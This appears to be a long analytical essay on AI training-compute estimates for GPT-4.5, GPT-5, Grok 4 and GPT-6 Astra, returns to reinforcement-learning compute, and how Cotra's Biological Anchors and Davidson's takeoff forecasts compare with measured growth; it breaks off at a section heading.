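- high: 100,000 chips × 10^15 × 0.4 × 165 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's figures are the 10th and 90th percentiles for each input separately, so a run at the low end of both would be unusual. In a comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, Vladimir Nesov assumed 100,000 chips running for three months and got about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI used 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, his figure would be 6 × 10^26.

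For GPT-5, Epoch AI thinks the total was probably below 10^26. It assumes that RL took between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining, and the estimate changes a great deal within that range. Suppose, for illustration, that pretraining took 3 × 10^25 FLOP:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | RL compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
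| 100% | 3.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| 200% | 6.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 |

The RL share alone changes the total by a factor of 2.7. GPT-5 could have matched the low figure for GPT-4.5, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, if pretraining took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and RL took twice that. So GPT-5 would have used more compute than GPT-4.5 only if its total was above the range Epoch AI thinks likely and GPT-4.5's total was near the bottom of its range. Epoch AI can therefore be more confident about which model used more compute than about either total.

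Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is further evidence against ranking models by compute. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the median estimate for GPT-5. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI spent money to try to make up for its competitors' better algorithms.

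At Grok 4's launch, xAI showed a chart in which RL compute was about as large as pretraining compute, again without numbers. If the two were equal in FLOP, each would have taken about 2.5 × 10^26, and Grok 4's pretraining would have used little more than half of the total compute Epoch AI gives for Grok 3. The chart may instead have shown chip time. Chips spend much of an RL run generating text one token at a time, which leaves a lot of their arithmetic capacity idle. If xAI got a quarter as many FLOP out of each chip-hour during RL as during pretraining, equal chip time would mean about 4 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and 1 × 10^26 of RL. RL compute would then be 25% of pretraining compute in FLOP, the unit that forecasts use, rather than the roughly 100% shown in the chart.

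### Why OpenAI trained a smaller model

According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute mainly because post-training could be scaled up with little compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. They also let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

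Epoch AI illustrates this with two budgets. With the older methods, OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new ones, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would give the same overall performance, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million.

These budgets show the size of the saving but are poor estimates of what the two models cost. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it estimates cost around $500 million. At the price Epoch AI uses elsewhere, about $6 million for 3 × 10^24 FLOP, $22 million would buy 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, far below its estimate for GPT-5. The example also keeps post-training spending at $2 million, but OpenAI almost certainly increased it.

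GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 only in the final training run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of OpenAI's finances that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI therefore probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or trained a smaller model for much longer, so cheaper training doesn't explain why it didn't use more compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time for either. RL experiments on a model the size of GPT-4.5 are slow and expensive, and RL also needs a large supply of suitable tasks, which take time to build.

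OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt to build GPT-5. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

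A run large enough to continue the old trend would also have taken up too many chips. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP needs at least 200,000. At 40% of peak speed, 200,000 H100s would take about 145 days to finish it. OpenAI also needed many of its chips to serve customers, which by one estimate used 44% of its compute. To release a model trained with 100 times more compute every two years, a company has to increase its capacity tenfold every year. You considers that growth unrealistic but thinks a three-year interval, which requires roughly fivefold annual growth, might be possible.

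OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run. Epoch AI gives this explanation less weight, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used its outputs to train a smaller one. It is impossible to tell from GPT-5 alone which explanation is right, since OpenAI would have chosen a modest base model in either case. The difference matters for later models because shortages of time and chips are temporary, whereas a company that has to keep its running costs down has a lasting reason to avoid very large models.

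GPT-5 also fit a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models were trained with less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. The largest training runs meanwhile grew about fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period. Some of those runs produced models that were not among the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

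### Why RL compute could grow so quickly

OpenAI increased RL compute about tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart. The figure comes from a chart in its o3 presentation, and the presenters did not explain what kind of compute the axis measured. Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that it was almost certainly RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute but already scored around 25% on AIME. A model trained with that little compute in total would have failed nearly every problem.

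RL compute could grow this quickly because it started out so small. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase hardly changes the cost of the whole run. Later increases are much more expensive:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | Added cost of the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
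| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as a developer's whole training budget. Epoch AI estimated that this budget grows about fourfold a year, whereas RL would grow 1,000-fold a year if it grew tenfold every four months. At those rates, RL gains about 2.4 orders of magnitude a year on the total, so it would take about ten months to reach parity from 1% of the total and about 15 months from 0.1%.

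How soon RL would catch up depended on how much compute it already used in early 2025, and there was little evidence about that. Epoch AI estimated that RL for DeepSeek's R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of pretraining. RL for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of the model it was built on. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI calculated less than 10^20 FLOP, under 0.01% of pretraining. The Nvidia and Microsoft models are probably weak evidence of how much RL compute it takes to reach the frontier, because their developers had first trained them on reasoning generated by other companies' models.

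Even the R1 estimate is doubtful. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 H800 chip-hours to train R1-Zero by RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. To perform 6 × 10^23 operations in that time, each chip would have had to average 1.7 × 10^15 per second, which is above the peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic and over 80% of the peak for 8-bit. Both figures may be right, since one is for R1 and the other for R1-Zero, but a share of 20% looks too high for R1-Zero. If the lower share is correct, RL produced R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics with even less compute than Epoch AI had thought.

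Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL. He said spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Epoch AI concluded that RL would probably reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026, if developers could find enough suitable problems and the gains extended beyond mathematics and coding.

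xAI's chart suggests that Grok 4 got there within two months of that forecast, at least in chip time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published comparable figures, so the forecast is plausible for them but unconfirmed.

### What more RL compute buys

A forecaster needs to know both how fast RL compute grows and how much each increase improves the model. Ord estimated that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference, and he checked this estimate against the o3 chart. On that chart, AIME accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold. The gain is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 on the o1 chart.

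Ord then asked how much more RL compute would equal a GPT generation, meaning about 100 times more pretraining. He treated that as equivalent to 1,000 times more inference, then doubled the number of orders of magnitude to convert to RL compute, which gives a factor of 1,000,000. He estimated that by October 2025 developers had already increased RL compute by about that much while at most doubling the cost of training. Another such increase would multiply the cost by a million. He concluded that cheap gains from RL were nearly over.

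The factor of a million depends on two uncertain exchange rates, and their errors compound. Villalobos and Atkinson's rate for most language tasks was one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute. With that range, Ord's method gives a factor of 10^4 to 10^8.

Epoch AI's claim about tripling post-training compute implies a much larger benefit from RL than Ord's estimate does. At Ord's rate, increasing RL compute 1,000-fold gives the same improvement as increasing pretraining compute 10-fold, so tripling RL compute is equivalent to only 44% more pretraining compute. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI attributes the whole improvement to the new training, including the share that Ord attributes to longer answers.

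OpenAI's decision makes sense at either rate. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, tripling it adds only 2% to training compute. Even at the less favorable rate, this improves the model as much as 44% more pretraining would.

A simple model shows how much compute a developer should move into RL. Suppose that performance rises by *a* points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute P and by *b* points for each tenfold increase in RL compute R, and that the gains add up. For a fixed total amount of compute, performance is then highest when R/P = b/a. If RL is at least as useful as pretraining, as Epoch AI claimed, it should get at least half of the total. Ord's rate makes *b* a third of *a*, so RL should get a quarter. Both shares are far above 1%, which is why developers moved compute into RL so quickly. The model also implies that once RL reaches its best share, a developer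 with more compute should increase pretraining as well.

That model assumes steady returns, but Khatri and colleagues found that they level off. In experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours altogether, they trained models by RL on mathematics problems and measured how often the models solved 1,000 problems they had held back. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

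Here C is RL compute, R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value they fitted for their best recipe in one set of runs, a model makes about 8% of its total gain by 0.3 × C_mid and 90% by 3 × C_mid. Another tenfold increase in compute can then add at most the remaining 10%. Someone who saw only the steep middle of the curve on a logarithmic chart could easily mistake it for a straight line and overestimate the gains from more compute.

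In the largest run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The training recipe, ScaleRL, had an estimated ceiling of 61%, with an error margin of about 2 points between repeated runs.

The ceiling is specific to the model, method and set of problems. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling in one comparison rose from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones. These results support Epoch AI's reply to Ord that the returns depend on the RL method.

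Khatri and colleagues' results also strengthen the case for large base models. They repeated the experiment with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, which surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. The two models differ in more than size, so size may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a developer whose RL run is close to its ceiling has a good reason to start again from a stronger pretrained model.

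Results from 2026 don't settle whether returns usually level off at the scales developers care about. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared an S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and another on both mathematics and coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued the run to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

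Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so it was impossible to choose between them from those steps alone. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off, so the straight line overestimated it more and more. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, in which training scores kept rising linearly with the logarithm of RL steps.

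Both teams tested their predictions over roughly a doubling of compute, while Ord's argument extends over a factor of a million. Kaplan and colleagues tracked pretraining loss over more than seven orders of magnitude. Forecasters have no comparable record for RL, so a forecast that assumes a particular return on RL compute should have much wider error bars than one about pretraining loss.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of improvement RL produces. If it only makes a model more likely to use approaches it could already use, pretraining limits how far RL can go. Cheng and colleagues compared models on a single attempt and on 1,024 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, RL on mathematics raised the Qwen model's single-attempt score but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a reasoning task the base model rarely solved, the single-attempt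 score rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting existing strategies can produce gains like the BoxNet result, so that result doesn't establish that RL taught the model something new. They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in 16 answers from the base model. Sixteen samples can easily miss a rare approach, so the base model may still have been capable of it.

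### What the case refutes

If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, GPT-5 is a counterexample both to the claim that a company must use more training FLOP to make a better model and to the claim that performance at GPT-5's level needs as much training compute as GPT-4.5 took. GPT-5 can use more inference compute on each answer, but a forecaster who set no limit on inference can't defend either claim on that basis.

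GPT-5's results are consistent with the claim that more training compute helps, other things being equal. OpenAI also changed the training method, the data and the length of the model's reasoning between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of compute. Grok 4's results are consistent with the claim too, since xAI used different methods from OpenAI. Khatri and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes trained with the same RL recipe is some evidence for the claim.

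GPT-5 also does not undermine forecasts about the largest training run. Grok 4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-5, so the largest runs had kept growing even though OpenAI's best model was not one of them. Forecasting the compute used in the largest run of 2025 was different from forecasting the compute used to train the best model, but few people needed to distinguish the two before reasoning models.

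Ranking the two OpenAI models by effective compute restores the expected order. If the new methods were worth a factor of ten in compute, GPT-5's 5 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 5 × 10^26, which is more than most of the range for GPT-4.5. But the factor comes from benchmark scores, so the restored order is not independent evidence that more effective compute produces a better model.

### GPT-6 as a test

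In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than it had used for GPT-4.5. It reasoned that RL compute would soon be as large as pretraining compute, so increasing it further would add substantially to the total, and that OpenAI was about to get many more chips. It acknowledged that a shortage of good pretraining data or RL tasks might prevent this.

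OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra came from its largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the hardware was Grace Blackwell, a newer generation than the H100.

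As of early October 2026 there appears to be no public estimate of Astra's training compute in FLOP. By a rough calculation, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would pass the high figure for GPT-4.5, 5.7 × 10^26, after 66 days. Each GPU can do about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% of peak they would together do about 10^20 per second, or 8.6 × 10^24 per day. An unofficial profile of Astra, *GPT 6*, dates its pretraining from about January to July 2026, a much longer period.

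Epoch AI's forecast is therefore very probably right. "Largest-ever" could refer to the number of chips instead of the number of operations, and OpenAI has not disclosed how long the full cluster ran. But GPT-4.5 would keep its lead only if the run was short or used the chips inefficiently. The conclusion is less certain if only pretraining counts, because OpenAI has not said how much of the compute went to RL, but Epoch AI's forecast was about the whole final training run.

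A related forecast is still undecided. In 2025, You told Transformer that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. By the calculation above, OpenAI's cluster would have reached 10^27 in about 116 days, so Astra may already have proved him wrong. Settling this would require a published compute count that separates pretraining from RL.

The counting rule has also become harder to apply. Axios reports that Astra is the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training. Those models also use compute, and forecasters haven't agreed whether to count it in Astra's total. Epoch AI had raised a similar question about larger models that generate training data for smaller ones.

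The forecast was not especially risky. OpenAI had increased training compute with every main GPT model before GPT-5, and the hardware for a larger run already existed somewhere in the industry. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated in December 2025 that the largest data center could complete more than 20 such runs in a month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so that is at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month.

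Epoch AI's explanation was more informative than its forecast, but it remains untested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment, but gives no proportions. If RL had caught up with pretraining and OpenAI then increased both, Epoch AI was right for the reason it gave. OpenAI may instead have trained a larger model simply because it finally had the chips.

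## Biological Anchors and the takeoff model built on it

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when a developer could afford the training run for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In Epoch AI's summary, the framework treats compute as the key bottleneck, so a forecast of compute can stand in for a forecast of the date. In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model of the wider economy on top of it. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, and Davidson's was 2043.

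By 2026 many forecasters expected such AI much sooner. Most of the evidence suggests that this shift came from an older error in forecasting how quickly algorithms would improve, although the arrival of reasoning models in the meantime is an obvious possible explanation.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra first estimated how much compute a transformative model would use while running. She assumed that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second and multiplied this by ten to allow for the limits of 2020 architectures. That gives 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, which is a second of activity at human speed. Neural networks of a given type use a fairly constant amount of compute per parameter, so she inferred that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

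She then converted this into training compute:

- training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the run-time FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time per useful piece of feedback.

Cotra's own example is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She assumed F = 10^11, P = 3 × 10^9, K = 1,700 and one hour of play, or 3,600 seconds, per data point. The model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^10, data points. Training therefore takes 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (Her printed formula has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, which would give 4 × 10^26, but her result uses the right number.)

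H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every word, but a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected animals for that ability over generations lasting months or years. Cotra split the possible horizons into three ranges and added three anchors based on other biological quantities. The weights are her probabilities that each anchor describes the minimum compute needed with 2020 algorithms.

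| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's compute up to age 32, scaled up about 1,000 times | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | the formula, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | the formula, with one parameter per byte of the human genome and H of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | the formula, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
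| Long horizon | the formula, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | the compute of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

If the compute requirement were very low, some company could already have trained a transformative model but passed up the profit. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, roughly what DeepMind had used for its StarCraft player AlphaStar, and discounted values up to 10^27. This raised the median of the lifetime anchor from 10^27 to 10^28.

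### From a training run to a date

Three trends turn this distribution into a forecast of dates. Better algorithms lower the requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the amount of compute a developer can buy. The chance that someone can afford the run by a given year is the share of the distribution below the amount of compute they can buy by then.

She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling about every two years until it approached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. On those assumptions, the largest run's budget would buy the median compute requirement by the early 2050s.

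*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that the distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that Cotra spent most of her time on it and relatively little on the three trends. The trends proved to be the weak point. An error in an annual growth rate compounds every year, whereas an error of one order of magnitude in the requirement makes little difference to such a wide distribution. If the probability were spread evenly over 20 orders of magnitude, each would hold only 5%.

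### What Cotra assumed about run time

In Cotra's formula, run-time compute is a rate of 10^16 FLOP per second of thought, so an hour of thought takes 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The formula does not let a smaller model make up for its size by spending longer on a problem than a person would. A task that needed brain-scale computation therefore required a network of that scale and a correspondingly large training run.

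Reasoning models reach similar totals by generating many tokens with a much smaller network. Suppose that o3-preview had 100 billion active parameters, so that each token took 2 × 10^11 FLOP. In its larger ARC-AGI run, OpenAI's system wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle, which would take 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. Cotra's hypothetical model would use that much in 19 minutes. OpenAI used this brain-scale amount of compute on each puzzle with a network thousands of times smaller than Cotra's, but repeated attempts by a small network may be worth far less than the same compute in a large one.

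Cotra did describe, in words, something close to a reasoning model. She suggested that developers might train a model to carry out short steps of explicit verbal reasoning, then have it combine many such steps in a long chain of logic or a tree search. They could then train the model to produce the final output directly. She compared this with the training of AlphaGo Zero, which Ord later used to illustrate the same loop.

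This passage appears among her reasons for thinking the effective horizon could be short, so in her framework reasoning models matter mainly as evidence about H. If they showed that the short-horizon anchor was right rather than the medium-horizon one, the median requirement would fall by a factor of 3,000, from 3 × 10^34 to 10^31 FLOP. That is much larger than the tenfold compute-equivalent gain Epoch AI found on benchmarks.

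The evidence on H is mixed. Cotra converts text into subjective time at about three tokens per second, so a 56,000-token chain of reasoning lasts around five hours. If RL rewards the model only at the end, each attempt is a medium-horizon data point. But RL on DeepSeek's R1-Zero used at most a fifth as much compute as pretraining and still greatly improved its mathematics. This fits a view Cotra reported, that predicting text teaches most of the useful concepts and only a little long-horizon training has to follow. She gave the short-horizon anchor a weight of 20%, and a forecaster who accepts this reading should raise that weight. The reading remains uncertain for work in which nobody can check an answer for months.

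### Davidson's model of the transition

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked, estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights the tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020. His median estimate is that training AI capable of full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

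The compute that counts toward this requirement is effective compute, which for the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

- effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson estimated that full automation needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, so on his best guesses 20% automation would come at around 10^32. He considered any gap from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

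He then estimated how fast developers would cross the gap. If growth came only from human investment, it would average about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing four orders of magnitude would take eight years. But partly automated research speeds up progress in both chips and software, which cuts the time to about five years with his best-guess settings. When he varied all the inputs at random, the median was about three years.

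His model put the median date for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at 2043, ten years before Cotra's, though both used the same distribution of training requirements. He gave three reasons for the earlier date: he expected companies to spend more on the largest training run, he included the speed-up from automated research, and he allowed for "enormous amounts of runtime compute" to reach full automation sooner.

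The model therefore includes a tradeoff between training and run-time compute. It also accounts for run-time compute by distinguishing the tasks an AI can perform from those it can automate. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks but can't automate them, because there are only enough chips to run one copy, and one copy can't replace all the human workers.

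Davidson expected the cost of running each copy of an AI to be a minor problem. A chip that does 10^14 FLOP per second costs about $1 an hour, which puts the equivalent of a brain at $10 an hour, so he assumed that AI would be cheaper than a person as soon as it could do a task. In a footnote, he allows for the opposite case, in which the first AI to manage a valuable task is very expensive and the price then falls. o3-preview fits this description well, since it cost hundreds of times more per puzzle than a person.

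The tradeoff between training and run-time compute in Davidson's model anticipated the economic side of reasoning models. More than a year before o1, Davidson saw that a developer short of training compute might reach a capability early by spending heavily at run time. A forecaster using his model had no reason to be surprised that such a capability first appeared as a costly demonstration.

The trade-off between training and inference compute doesn't explain why longer thinking began to improve results in late 2024. That change came from RL, so the rate at which inference could replace training was a result of research. Davidson's framework counts better training methods as software progress, which enters only as a multiplier on training compute. It also has no term for data or training environments, as he acknowledges, although a supply of checkable tasks is one of the main things RL needs.

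### How the growth forecasts turned out

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares both forecasts with what happened. It draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, which used Epoch AI's measurements. The forecasts projected that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and the measured factor was 10.7.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Measured |
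|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest run | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 follows from the other two forecast figures. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about 77% of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on both spending and the price of compute. They left out the growing length of training runs, which accounts for much of the remaining difference. The rates depend on the period and the version of the model, and Crox elsewhere compares annual growth factors of 12 and 2.5.

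Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on work by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, reasoning that researchers had been able to optimize directly for the image benchmark but could not yet measure progress on transformative AI.

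Her adjustment from 1.7 down to 1.3 explains about 30% of the error on a logarithmic scale. The other 70% came from the source, which gave 1.7 where Epoch AI later measured 3.0. Alexander attributes this gap to algorithms improving at very different speeds on different tasks. Researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on AlexNet's task, but frontier models still had much room to improve.

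Cotra had said that this was the part of the model she had researched least, and at least two readers questioned it. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important growth rates instead of distributions.

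Crox then reran Davidson's model, whose original interactive version put full automation at around 2040. He entered the faster growth rates and lowered the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms.

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original model | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
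| Average over scenarios, with growth slowing in most of them | 2030 |

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's numbers. This overstates the effect of the growth rates, which alone bring the date forward only to 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 depends on the lower requirement, which Crox did not measure.

He estimated the compute needed for full automation by working backward from current models. He judged that systems of late 2024, including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and took 2.5% as his central figure. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. If a model at 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP could automate 1% of tasks, full automation would need 5 × 10^32. Starting from 2.5% instead lowers this to 2 × 10^32.

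Crox admits that the share of tasks is hard to ground in data. He also estimated the effective compute of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their prices. The method has the advantage of starting from real AI systems instead of brains, but it keeps Davidson's guess about the size of the gap. In his conservative scenario, Crox widened the gap to eight orders of magnitude and assumed growth would slow sharply, which moved full automation to the mid-2030s.

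### Whether reasoning models caused the miss

Alexander sees reasoning models as one of only two sharp changes in recent AI history, but doubts that they were a major cause of Cotra's error. He argues that they changed something her model did not measure, and that their effect was probably too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

His first reason is weak because effective compute is supposed to capture any improvement in what a training run can achieve. A large enough gain from reasoning would therefore belong in the model even if Cotra had no separate term for it.

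The second reason is easy to check. Suppose that reasoning training brought a single tenfold gain, in line with Epoch AI's central estimate. The number of years this saves is 1 divided by the yearly growth in orders of magnitude:

- at 3.6 times a year: 1 / log10(3.6) = 1 / 0.556 ≈ 1.8 years
- at 10.7 times a year: 1 / log10(10.7) = 1 / 1.03 ≈ 1.0 year

Even a hundredfold gain, the top of Epoch AI's range for individual benchmarks, would save only 3.6 years at the slower rate. Cotra's median is 10 to 25 years later than the dates forecasters discuss in 2026.

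The timing also supports Alexander. Cotra moved her own median forward by a decade, to 2040, in August 2022. That was two years before o1, so reasoning models did not prompt the change.

The threefold figure for algorithmic progress also predates reasoning models. Epoch AI derived it from how well language models released between 2012 and 2023 predict text. So the forecast of 1.3 times a year had failed before anyone trained a model to reason at length. Compounded over the six years from 2020 to 2026, the difference between 1.3 and 3.0 comes to about 2.2 orders of magnitude, compared with one for a single tenfold gain.

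One could object that reasoning models raise the growth rate rather than provide a one-time gain. Developers have kept increasing RL compute and improving RL methods, and they can train each model on the best reasoning of the last. Estimates made since reasoning models appeared put algorithmic progress higher, at about six times a year, though the range is wide. One comparison of models trained with similar compute gives about four times a year, but its sample is very small. Some estimates for mathematics and coding exceed ten times a year.

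One way to quantify the objection is to assume that reasoning models explain the whole increase from threefold to sixfold a year. This is generous to the objection, because the newer estimates also use different methods and tests. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would then grow about 21-fold a year. The table applies each rate to the gap Crox saw in late 2024, from o1 at about 10^27 effective FLOP to full automation at 2 × 10^32.

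| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time saved by one tenfold gain | Time to cover 5.3 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times (the forecasts) | 1.8 years | 9.5 years |
| 10.7 times (before reasoning models) | 1.0 year | 5.1 years |
| 21 times (sixfold algorithmic progress) | 0.8 years | 4.0 years |

Correcting the earlier underestimate brings the forecast date forward by more than four years, and continuing gains from reasoning would bring it forward by at most about one more. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress adds 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.6 in the two years since o1, compared with 2.2 from the earlier underestimate.

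If the higher rate lasts, its share of the total will grow, because 0.3 a year is nearly as large as Cotra's yearly error. The rate is doubtful to last, because once RL compute matches pretraining compute, it can no longer grow faster than the whole training budget. Better methods and training on a model's own solutions might keep the rate up, but neither has a long record.

Crox said that if reasoning models had raised algorithmic progress to tenfold a year or more, the world might resemble his aggressive scenario, in which AI automates every task by the end of 2026. With less than three months left, that looks very unlikely. But the scenario also assumed a narrower gap and more capable models at the start, so its failure would not show which assumption was wrong.

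Reasoning models could also have affected Crox's result through the lower requirement, since o1 was among the systems he used to judge current automation. The effect is small even if o1 is the only reason he chose 2.5% over 1%. Using 2.5% gives a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and using 1% gives 5 × 10^32, a difference of 0.4 orders of magnitude, or about five months of growth at 10.7 times a year.

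Alexander's conclusion holds for the growth forecasts. H is more uncertain, and reasoning models could affect it far more than any benchmark gain suggests. If developers can get these models to do long tasks mostly through short-horizon training, the compute requirement in Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor would fall by 3.5 orders of magnitude. That would move the predicted date 6.3 years earlier at the forecast growth rate, or 3.4 years earlier at the measured one.

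### The trouble with one scale for every improvement

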